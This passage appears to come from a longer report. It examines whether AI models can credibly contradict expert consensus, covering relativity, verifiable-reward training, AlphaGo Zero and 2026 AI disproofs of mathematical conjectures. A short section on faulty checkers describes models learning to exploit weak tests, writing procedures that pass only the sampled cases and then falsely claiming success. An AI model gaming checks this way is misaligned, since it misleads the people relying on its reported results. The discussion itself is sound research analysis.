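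Passing an Einstein test therefore shows that a model can dissent when the consensus is wrong, but not how often it would dissent when the consensus is right, which is also needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. A more informative test would mix theories that later failed with theories that survived, and present the anomalies of both. A model that rejected half of each group would correctly reject some theories that failed, but its dissent would provide no evidence that a theory was wrong.

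### Flight and the written record

In 2024 the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argued that a model trained on the text of its time would fail such a test no matter how large and clean the text was. Their example was heavier-than-air flight, about which most expert writing was sceptical. In 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that he had no faith in any form of aerial navigation other than ballooning. In October 1903 the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew that December, although the advice from a model that reproduced what experts had written by then would have been to give up.

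That is probably right about how such a model would have answered a direct question. But the record also contained evidence on the other side, including the flight of birds and the roughly 2,000 glides Otto Lilienthal made in Germany before his death in 1896. It also contained a clue to one of the main technical problems. Engineers calculated lift using an eighteenth-century figure for air pressure that was about 50% too high. Samuel Langley had published a lower figure in 1891, so a careful reader could have noticed the conflict.

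The Wrights knew of Langley's figure, but their 1901 glider convinced them because it produced much less lift than they had calculated. They then built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 model wings. They could not have learned from reading which wing shape worked best, because nobody had made the measurements. Their advantage came from experiments, so a human scholar who only read the literature would have had the same problem as a language model.

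### Relativity without an anomaly

General relativity is a more interesting example because Einstein found it without doing experiments. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses it to argue that language models are structurally incapable of this type of discovery. He distinguishes three ways of reasoning. Deduction works out the consequences of known rules. Induction finds a general rule in many observations. Abduction proposes a new explanation for a surprising fact. He thinks language models are good at deduction and induction but lack abduction.

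Zahavy argues that induction could not have led to general relativity because the data gave almost no reason to abandon Newton. Measurements had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to acceleration matches its response to gravity, as Newton's physics assumed. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found hardly any to reduce. To explain Mercury's orbit, adding a planet would have been much simpler than replacing the geometry of space. Deduction would have failed too, because the new theory's axioms did not follow from the old ones. Zahavy thinks Einstein found them by imagining physical experiences, such as falling, and that an AI would need a simulated physical world to do the same.

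The first part of Zahavy's argument is even stronger for a model trained by imitation. Such a model is scored on how well it predicts text, and physicists who wrote about gravity in 1910 nearly always followed Newton. Rejecting his theory would have made the model's predictions of their text worse, even if the planets' observed orbits had differed greatly from the theory.

But Zahavy also concedes points that weaken the conclusion. He accepts that a model could search the literature for inconsistencies and find that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. That would have given the model a reason to question Newton without any new measurement. He also thinks that a modern model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly derive general relativity. It might have avoided a mistake about static gravitational fields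 that delayed Einstein by about two years.

Some of those assumptions were already in print by 1911, the cutoff in Hassabis's version of the test. In a 1907 review article, Einstein published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity. A model with a 1911 cutoff and access to German physics journals could therefore have read about the leap that Zahavy considers beyond it. It would mostly be left with the long mathematical search, which he considers within reach. A test of whether a model can make the leap itself would have to use only text from before 1907.

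In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda (2026) summarise two replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached the equations of general relativity by another route, deriving them mostly by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. But quantum field theory didn't exist in 1911, so this route would not help a model with that cutoff. Farmer suggests that some discoveries consist of recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, which doesn't require a body. Einstein's insight may have been one of these, since physicists already knew that two apparently different kinds of mass always had the same value. This reply is more promising for a model that learns from text, because both kinds of mass, and the measurements showing their equality, were in the literature.

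Balani and Panda agree that embodiment isn't necessary, and use Max Planck as their example. In their account, classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate infinite energy, and Planck avoided this absurd result in 1900 by proposing that energy comes in discrete amounts. No bodily experience was involved. They conclude that models lack a physical mechanism that gives errors consequences serious enough to force a change of theory.

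The history doesn't fit this account very well. Planck was reacting mainly to new measurements from Berlin, which showed that the radiation formula he had been defending failed at long wavelengths. He first found a formula that matched the data and then looked for a derivation. The problem of infinite energy became prominent only later. So he did have an error signal, and it came from experiments. Balani and Panda also cite results in which the spread of a model's answers stayed nearly the same as causal tasks got harder, while its accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. This is a good reason not to treat a model's confidence as evidence that its dissent is correct, but it doesn't show that errors must carry a physical penalty.

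*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of physics into three stages: predicting patterns, finding equations that fit the data (such as Kepler's laws and Planck's first formula), and building theories on principles (such as relativity). AI's most prominent contributions have recently moved in the opposite direction, from finding equations to making accurate predictions without an explicit theory. In the paper's table of discoveries, the space for new mathematical frameworks invented by AI contains only a question mark.

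Shalyt and colleagues attribute this trend to what developers have chosen to reward, not to a fixed limit on what AI can do. They find that models lack the skills of asking the right question and of sticking with a risky hypothesis long enough to test it. Hla's experiment could not have measured the first skill, because he chose the questions. In 1911 hardly any physicist other than Einstein thought Newton's theory of gravity urgently needed replacing, so a model that raised the question unprompted would already have departed from the consensus.

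### Imitation or isolation

Unlike the argument from flight, the argument from relativity can't apply to every learner without experiments, because Einstein was almost such a learner himself. He had physically felt acceleration, but so had every physicist who disagreed with him. Otherwise he worked from much the same published record that a historical model would be trained on. His success is a counterexample to the idea that dissent without independent evidence must be noise.

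Such dissent may still be wrong more often than right. Even among the best physicists of the time, most proposed replacements for Newton's theory of gravity failed. Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström read the same literature and published their own theories in the years before 1915, but observations ruled both out. Einstein's 1913 draft theory was also wrong.

Einstein could spend eight years on the problem, discarding theories that conflicted with his principles or with Mercury's orbit and trying again. Imitation training never requires a model to test theories and discard the ones that fail. A model might still search for alternatives if prompted, but its training would not have taught it to prefer the ones that worked.

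Mercury also shows how people in 1911 could have recognised a correct dissent. Its orbit was turning by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers had already published this figure. In November 1915 Einstein calculated that his new equations produced this discrepancy without any adjustment. If a model with a 1911 cutoff had produced only the claim that space was curved, physicists would have been right to ignore it. If it had also derived the 43 arcseconds, they could have checked the calculation and would have had a strong reason to take the claim seriously, however the model had been trained.

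## Does reinforcement learning with checkable rewards remove the suspicion?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model tries out answers, an automatic checker tests them, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. Where the checker is reliable, this removes much of the suspicion that a model is wrong when it contradicts experts, because the model now has information that didn't come from them. Some suspicion remains, because the model can only learn from answers it happens to try, and many checkers rely on answers that experts wrote.

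### How a checker changes what a model learns

A standard method is group relative policy optimization, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). They took the scores from a reward model, but later systems often use an automatic checker instead. The model first writes several different answers to the same question. The checker then gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Next, the training program calculates how far each answer is above or below the group's average:

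advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Finally, the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with larger adjustments for advantages further from zero.

Suppose a programming textbook says that nobody can sort five items with fewer than eight comparisons in the worst case. (In fact seven are always enough.) A developer asks a model for a procedure that needs at most seven, and the checker runs each answer on all 120 possible orderings of the items. Of eight answers, seven follow the textbook and fail. The eighth contradicts the textbook and passes. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the dissenting answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. (*OR Else* (2026) notes that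 such values depend on how the standard deviation is defined. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing it gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

Imitation training would have had the opposite effect. *DeepSeekMath* describes fine-tuning on demonstrations as giving every human-selected text a weight of 1, whereas its reinforcement learning method weights the model's own answers by their advantage, which can be negative. If 1% of programming texts describe the seven-comparison procedure, imitation pulls a model that produces it one time in eight back towards one time in 100. Training with the checker makes the model produce the procedure more often, however few people have written it down.

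Training with a checker also penalizes false dissent. On a question where the seven textbook answers pass and the one departure fails, the textbook answers get +0.38 each and the departure gets −2.65. Training therefore makes dissent more frequent where the experts are wrong and less frequent where they are right, which raises the likelihood ratio. The earlier model dissented on 20% of the experts' 100 errors and on 2% of their 9,900 correct answers, so it was right in one in eleven of its disputes. If training changed those rates to 60% and 0.2%, it would dissent correctly 60 times and incorrectly about 20 times, so it would be right in three quarters of its disputes.

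This contradicts the premise that the model has no access to the facts except through experts. Running a new procedure on 120 orderings produces a small observation that no expert needs to have made.

### Go without human games

The clearest historical case comes from the board game Go, where the rules determine who wins. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play its famous move 37 at one in 10,000, so a program that only imitated humans would almost never have played it.

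*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a later version, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games. It started from random play, with only the rules. For each move, a search guided by a neural network ran 1,600 simulations of possible continuations. After each game, the researchers trained the network to predict the winner and the moves that the search had selected. As the network improved, the search became stronger and gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

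To find out how much the human games mattered, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design to predict expert moves. It became very good at this, predicting 60.4% of them correctly. AlphaGo Zero's network matched the experts' moves less often, but the program beat the version trained on human games within the first 24 hours of training.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later favoured variations that were previously unknown. After losing to another version of AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said that computers tell us "humans are completely wrong" about Go (quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). But Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 human games and found that AI had caused only a modest,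 short-lived disruption in the distribution of opening moves. The experts seem to have been right about a good deal, at least in the opening.

Go is an unusually favourable case, though. Its checker is perfect and covers every game. Search also accounted for much of AlphaGo Zero's strength: its network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Language models usually train on complete answers they have sampled, with no comparable search to improve them.

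*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discusses another difference. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves, but random text would almost never contain a correct proof or program, so developers have to start from a model that has already learned to imitate. Such a model produces useful answers often enough for them to be rewarded, but most of the answers it tries are ones its imitation training made likely.

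### Answers the model never tries

If all eight answers to a question fail, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Every advantage is therefore 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that these are the questions where the model most needs to learn something new. The less likely the model is to produce a correct answer, the more often all eight fail.

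| Chance that one answer is correct | Groups of 8 with at least one correct answer | Groups of 64 with at least one correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 6.2% |

The more thoroughly a model has absorbed an error that experts share, the harder the error is to correct with reinforcement learning, because the model less often writes a correct answer for the checker to reward. If the model gives the textbook's wrong answer every time, even a perfect checker will have no correct answer to reward.

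Something like this may have happened in Sagtani and Garg's *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). They built 1,877 artificial tasks about diagnosing failures in AI training, with a program to grade the answers. In a pilot, learning from 1,200 demonstrations raised the score on the hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785. Sixty steps of reinforcement learning then added only 0.22 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The remaining errors were mostly the same in every answer the model gave to a question, so the grades probably gave little basis for preferring one answer over another. Sixty steps is a short run, so longer training might have done more.

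### Sharpening or discovery?

Researchers have argued since at least 2024 about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. They usually test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If training creates new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the original model can't solve even in many attempts.

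Yue and colleagues made this comparison for several model families in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
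| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 in at least one of its many attempts. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. With so many attempts, some correct answers could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. For most of those problems, the original model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning.

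Others have found the same pattern. In *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), more questions lost a verified solution through training than gained one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a small test of a 14-billion-parameter model. Training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but the original model solved more when given 64 attempts.

Whether training creates new ability matters less for judging a dispute with experts than it might seem. Suppose a model gives the correct dissenting answer to some question 1% of the time. Over 256 attempts, it has a 92% chance of producing that answer at least once, so by this measure it can nearly always solve the problem. But someone who asks once has a 99% chance of getting the experts' error, and someone who asks 256 times won't know which answer to believe. Training that raised the 1% to 50% would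 greatly change the answers people get, even if it created no new ability.

Training with a checker can make a rare answer common because it is right, whereas a low temperature favours whatever answer is already most common. Sharpening can't help if the model never produces the correct answer.

Some experiments do find gains that look like new abilities. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, trained a small model for much longer than usual and reported that it solved problems the original model failed however many attempts it had. Yue's experiments were shorter and left open whether more training would eventually let a model solve problems that its original could not.

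One explanation for such gains is that small improvements on single steps multiply over a chain of steps. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models only on single operations in four artificial systems of algebra, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes a five-step chain about 0.24% of the time. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the chain about 17% of the time. In the experiments, success on chains closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps.

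Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability because they treat any success rate below about 2.3% as inability. That threshold is high, since a model with a 0.24% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time. Yue's measure might count the same improvement as sharpening. For longer chains, the distinction matters little in practice. With ten steps, the same change raises the success rate from about one in 170,000 to one in 35, and nobody would have found the solution by sampling the original model.

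The harder question is whether models learn to put steps together in ways they have never seen. Here the evidence conflicts:

- In *Composition-RL* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems made of two linked parts raised a small model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%.
- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended chains of calculations from two parts to between three and five, but only if the model had first seen demonstrations with two parts. Without them it didn't improve, although it could do each part separately. This is in tension with an earlier study in which models did learn to combine skills they already had.
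- In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four text transformations in a row. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3%. After a warm-up on worked examples had brought accuracy to between 40% and 48%, it reached between 50% and 61%.
- In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where a mathematics problem called for a new strategy.

Cai and colleagues got past the original model's limits with help from a teacher model. Ordinary training lowered the share of problems solved in 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average across five models. They then added three rounds in which the teacher wrote worked solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could solve, followed by more reinforcement learning. This raised the share by 9.8 points. The new ideas seem to have come from imitating the teacher, and the checker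 made them reliable.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) still calls the findings mixed and inconclusive. But most of them fit together reasonably well if checkable rewards can strengthen and extend anything a model already does occasionally, but can't improve it where it never succeeds. On this view, a model could correct the experts if it can reach the correction through steps it sometimes gets right, even when it would almost never have produced the whole chain before training. It would be much less likely to invent something like the curved space of general relativity.

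These experiments used small open models and fairly short training, so they don't set a limit for the strongest systems. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 produced something no person had written. This shows that AI can go beyond its sources, but not how much this kind of training contributed.

### When the checker depends on experts

A checker that runs a program or verifies a proof tests the answer itself. Many of the checkers used in training only compare the answer with a reference answer, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). The reference answer usually comes from an expert or from a source that experts wrote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes factual questions, checked by database lookup, among the subjects suitable for this training.

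If the reference answer is wrong, the reward trains the model to repeat the error. In the sorting example, suppose the developer asks only for the smallest number of comparisons and takes the answer, eight, from the textbook. The seven answers that repeat the textbook now get +0.38 each, and the correct one gets −2.65. The model still indirectly imitates the experts, because it is rewarded for reaching their conclusions even though it no longer copies their words.

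Reinforcement learning against an expert-written answer key isn't quite the same as imitation, because the key fixes only the final answer and leaves the model free to find its own method. Suppose 2% of the reference answers contain random slips. A sound method will match the other 98%, and no simple method will match the slips too. A model that has learned the sound method may therefore correctly contradict the key where the key is wrong. But if the experts got the wrong answers from a faulty formula, the model can earn full marks by learning that formula. As with Krestnikov's small models, random errors do much less damage than consistent ones.

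A checker that doesn't rely on experts can still be faulty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes programs that exploit weak tests. If the sorting checker tried only ten of the 120 orderings, a procedure that worked on those ten and failed on others could get the same +2.65 as a correct one. The model would then learn to write procedures that pass those ten tests, and its confident claim to have beaten the textbook would be false. *DeepSeekMath* warns that training methods treat the reward as fully reliable, although even careful annotators make mistakes.

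A model can also reach correct final answers through bad reasoning. Yue's team examined the six competition problems that a trained model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For two of them, none of the correct answers came with a valid argument. A checker that looks only at the answer would have rewarded all six. So when a model trained this way disputes a textbook result, it helps to know whether the checker tested arguments or only compared final answers.

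### Questions without a checker

The reward also covers only questions whose answers are checked during training. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that even where automatic checks exist, they usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. Whether the training makes a model's disagreement with experts more credible on other questions depends on how far the gains carry over to those questions.

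The gains from this training carry over partly to new questions of the same kind. In Yue's experiment, accuracy with one attempt rose by 33 percentage points on the training problems and by 18 on new ones. Between steps 150 and 450, it rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones. Much of the later gain was therefore specific to problems the model had practised. On a separate, easier set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 76.3%. Some of that rise may have come from learning to present answers properly, since the original models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text.

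The gains carry over less well to tasks that differ from those in training. In Sagtani and Garg's study, reinforcement learning after training on demonstrations added only 0.33 percentage points on such tasks.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) offers the most direct comparison of checked and open-ended questions, and it separates the subject of the training questions from the source of the reward. Training with a checker improved open-ended answers only up to a point, whichever questions the researchers used. Larger gains required a reward model, and they grew as the training questions became more open-ended. But automatic judges scored those answers, and an answer can score higher without being truer, so even these gains are weak evidence about whether the model or the experts would be right in a dispute.

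In the same comparison, training on ordinary chat questions with a reward model improved performance in mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics with a checker. This suggests that most of the improvement probably didn't come from information the checker supplied. A likelier explanation is that the models made better use of what they had already learned. These were small models answering in a single turn without extended reasoning, so the result may not hold for long training on hard problems.

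There is very little direct evidence on whether training with checkable rewards makes models more accurate when they contradict experts in subjects like medicine or history. Habits such as looking for mistakes and trying another approach plausibly help in any subject, but they can't supply a missing observation. Suppose a model trained this way on mathematics objects to the dose a hospital has set for a child. If it has found a mistake in the multiplication, its training is relevant, and a nurse can redo the calculation. But if it objects that the drug doesn't work, it is still relying on what doctors and other people have written, because it learned nothing about the drug from practising mathematics.

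## What do the mathematical beliefs overturned by AI show?

Disputes between a model and the experts are easiest to settle in mathematics, because the model can supply a proof or a counterexample that other people can check. In 2026 AI systems overturned at least half a dozen beliefs that many mathematicians or computer scientists held, so a model that learned from experts can correct them. But the reason to accept each correction was that it passed a check that doesn't depend on how the model was trained. These cases therefore give much less reason to trust a model's disagreement with experts when nobody has checked it.

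### Search with verification

A system that uses search with verification generates many candidate answers and keeps only those that a checker accepts. Unlike training with a checker, search leaves the model unchanged and only selects which of its outputs people see. Because people are trusting the check, the model can be wrong almost every time, and what it learned to imitate hardly matters. In principle, a fast enough program that typed at random would do just as well.

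Google DeepMind presented an early system of this kind, FunSearch, in 2023. A language model wrote short programs that built mathematical objects, and a second program ran them, scored the results and put the best programs back into the model's prompt. One task was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions in each direction, so that no three formed a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points; the previous record was 496.

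AlphaEvolve, a successor from 2025, worked on multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that a method Volker Strassen published in 1969, applied twice, multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices using 49 multiplications of single numbers. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Anyone can check such a method by expanding the formulas. Neither system strongly contradicted the experts, though, because a record is only the best result found so far.

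A larger search needs a better checker. Suppose one candidate in a million is right and the checker wrongly passes 1% of the others. A search through a million candidates will then produce about one right answer and 10,000 wrong ones. A checker that never passes a wrong answer would leave only the right one.

The systems that overturned beliefs in 2026 did more of their searching within their own reasoning. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model behind OpenAI's largest release of results mostly worked from a single prompt per problem and used much of its reasoning for verification. Independent checks came afterwards from mathematicians or Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language.

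### Unit distances

In May, one of OpenAI's internal models disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been widely believed. A 2005 reference book that OpenAI quotes called the underlying question possibly the best-known problem in its field. The conjecture had survived for 80 years, but this was weaker evidence that it was true than it seems.

According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (2026), the model's original result shows that *n* points can have about *n* to the power 1 + 10⁻³⁸ pairs at distance one. For the extra exponent to double the number of pairs, *n* would need about 3 × 10³⁷ digits. Even with Sawin's later exponent of 1.014, doubling takes about 3 × 10²¹ points. Nobody could have found these arrangements by drawing points or running a computer experiment, so decades of failure to find a counterexample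 that way was weak evidence for the conjecture.

Outside mathematicians checked the proof by reading it. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, who said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

### A counterexample to check by hand

In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only polynomials, which are formulas built by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around a point. Where it isn't zero, nearby points go to different places. As Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), for polynomials in complex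 numbers a determinant that is never zero has to be constant. The conjecture held that any polynomial map whose determinant is never zero can be reversed by another polynomial map, so two different points could never go to the same place, however far apart.

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes a conjecture as something mathematicians believe but haven't proved. Specialists were less united about the conjecture that A.I. disproved. Arno van den Essen, who wrote a standard book on the subject, titled a 1997 article about it *To Believe or Not to Believe*.

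Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the counterexample after Akhil Mathew had prompted the question. It is short enough to write out, as Aragon does in *One Tiny Map*. The map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*:

*a* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*b* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*c* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Three different points go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second and third points in the table, *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2.

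| Starting point | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 + 0 = −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

Because the map sends all three points to the same place, nobody can tell from the result which one it started from, so the map has no inverse.

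The rest of the check is to show that the Jacobian determinant is the same everywhere. This takes a little calculus, but a substitution makes it short. For any point where *x* isn't zero, let *s* = 1/*x* and *t* = *y* + 1/*x*. The formulas for *a* and *b* then become much simpler:

*a* = *t*² + *st* − *ct*³

*b* = 4*t* + 2*s* − 3*ct*²

The step from (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*s*, *t*, *c*) has determinant *x*, and the step from (*s*, *t*, *c*) to (*a*, *b*, *c*) has determinant −2*s*. The determinant of the whole map is their product, −2*sx*, which equals −2 wherever *x* isn't zero because *s* is 1/*x*. Since this determinant is a polynomial, it must also equal −2 when *x* is zero.

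Eliminating *s* from the two formulas shows why the map works:

*ct*³ − 2*t*² + *bt* − 2*a* = 0

The points that the map sends to a given (*a*, *b*, *c*) come from solving this cubic equation for *t*. A cubic usually has three complex solutions, so the map usually sends three points to the same place. Two of these points could merge only where two solutions of the cubic merge. The slope of the cubic at a solution is 2*s*, and it is zero where two solutions merge, which would make *x* = 1/*s* infinite. The points therefore stay apart, which is how the map can be reversible near every point without being reversible overall.

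A reader who has done this arithmetic doesn't need to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or the model. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also independently confirms that the map is a counterexample, using Isabelle, another proof checker. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The map doesn't settle the two-variable case.

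In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a few days after the announcement, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared. In this ordinary conversation, Claude confidently replied that there was no counterexample and that the conjecture remained open. Its knowledge cutoff was probably before July. A version of Claude had itself produced the counterexample during a long search. Someone deciding between the two answers by how authoritative they sounded might easily have chosen the denial.

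### Speed limits that nobody had proved

Several of the overturned beliefs concerned how fast a computer can do something. The method of multiplication taught in schools takes about *n*² steps for numbers with *n* digits. Around 1956, Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could be faster, according to the mathematician David Harvey in The Conversation's *We've found a quicker way to multiply really big numbers*. Kolmogorov felt that after thousands of years of multiplying, people would already have found a faster method if one existed, which Harvey calls a superb example of the argument from ignorance. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster method.

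In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that multiplying two *n*-digit numbers requires about *n* log *n* steps. Harvey and van der Hoeven proved in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* that this speed is achievable. The other half of the conjecture, that nothing can be faster, was unproven but widely believed. Quanta Magazine (2019) reported that Joris van der Hoeven viewed the result as a kind of mathematical speed limit. Communications of the ACM said more strongly that no one thought multiplication could take only roughly *n* steps.

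On 6 October OpenAI published an algorithm from one of its internal models that uses very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. Mowshowitz thinks this was probably the most shocking of that day's results, because very few people would have predicted any improvement. The improvement is far too small to be useful, and the algorithm still takes far more than *n* steps. But the belief it overturned had much the same support as Kolmogorov's, plus several decades of failed attempts by people who knew about Karatsuba.

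Matrix multiplication shows that experts can also be too optimistic. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps for two *n*-by-*n* matrices, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many hoped it could be brought arbitrarily close to 2. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25, and on 24 November the company published a proof that it can go no lower. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report, outlines the argument. With a lower exponent, computing networks that look for repeated entries in lists could be compressed beyond a known limit. According to Kasanmascheff, Aaronson was less surprised by the value 2.25 than by a proof of any lower limit above 2.

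An AI that had only learned to say that experts underestimate what is possible would have been right about multiplying whole numbers but wrong about multiplying matrices, so OpenAI's models had to establish each answer separately.

### The exponential time hypothesis

The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle made up of a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables. Each condition mentions at most three variables, and the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies them all. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis was that in the worst cases, the number of steps every method needs is at least 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of *n*.

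On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved this hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, gives the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly *e* to the power *n* ÷ √(log *n*). The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it does so very slowly. Ignoring constant factors, it drops below 1% of *n* only once *n* has more than 4,300 digits.

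The result mattered because much other work had assumed the hypothesis. Daniel Lokshtanov, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. A proof that a problem is hard if the hypothesis holds is still valid, but it no longer gives any reason to think that the problem is hard.

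More researchers relied on the hypothesis than were confident in it. In *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability*, Impagliazzo and Paturi (2013) wrote that they had called it a hypothesis rather than a conjecture because they were "agnostic about whether it is actually true". Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted it publicly for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated, in an interview reproduced in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. A model that only imitated Williams would also have been right, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models supplied an algorithm.

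Both companies also published Lean proofs. OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams then began organising an independent review. The page for Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), lists human understanding of the proof as "some parts", meaning that people did not yet understand all of it.

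A month later, an OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture was that any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron are connected by a reasonably short path of edges, meaning one whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of flat sides. This matters for linear programming, where a popular method moves from corner to corner in search of the best solution. The disproof passed a check in the proof checker Lean. It was already reasonable to doubt the conjecture, because Francisco Santos had disproved Warren Hirsch's original, stronger version in 2010.

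### What the old beliefs rested on

None of these beliefs had been proved, so they were much more likely to be wrong than a well-tested consensus. The 2026 results provide very little evidence about whether a model would be right if it contradicted the conservation of energy.

The overturned beliefs also don't show that experts' guesses in mathematics are usually wrong. AI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. In November it proved a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Such results get less attention as evidence about experts because they fit what people already believed.

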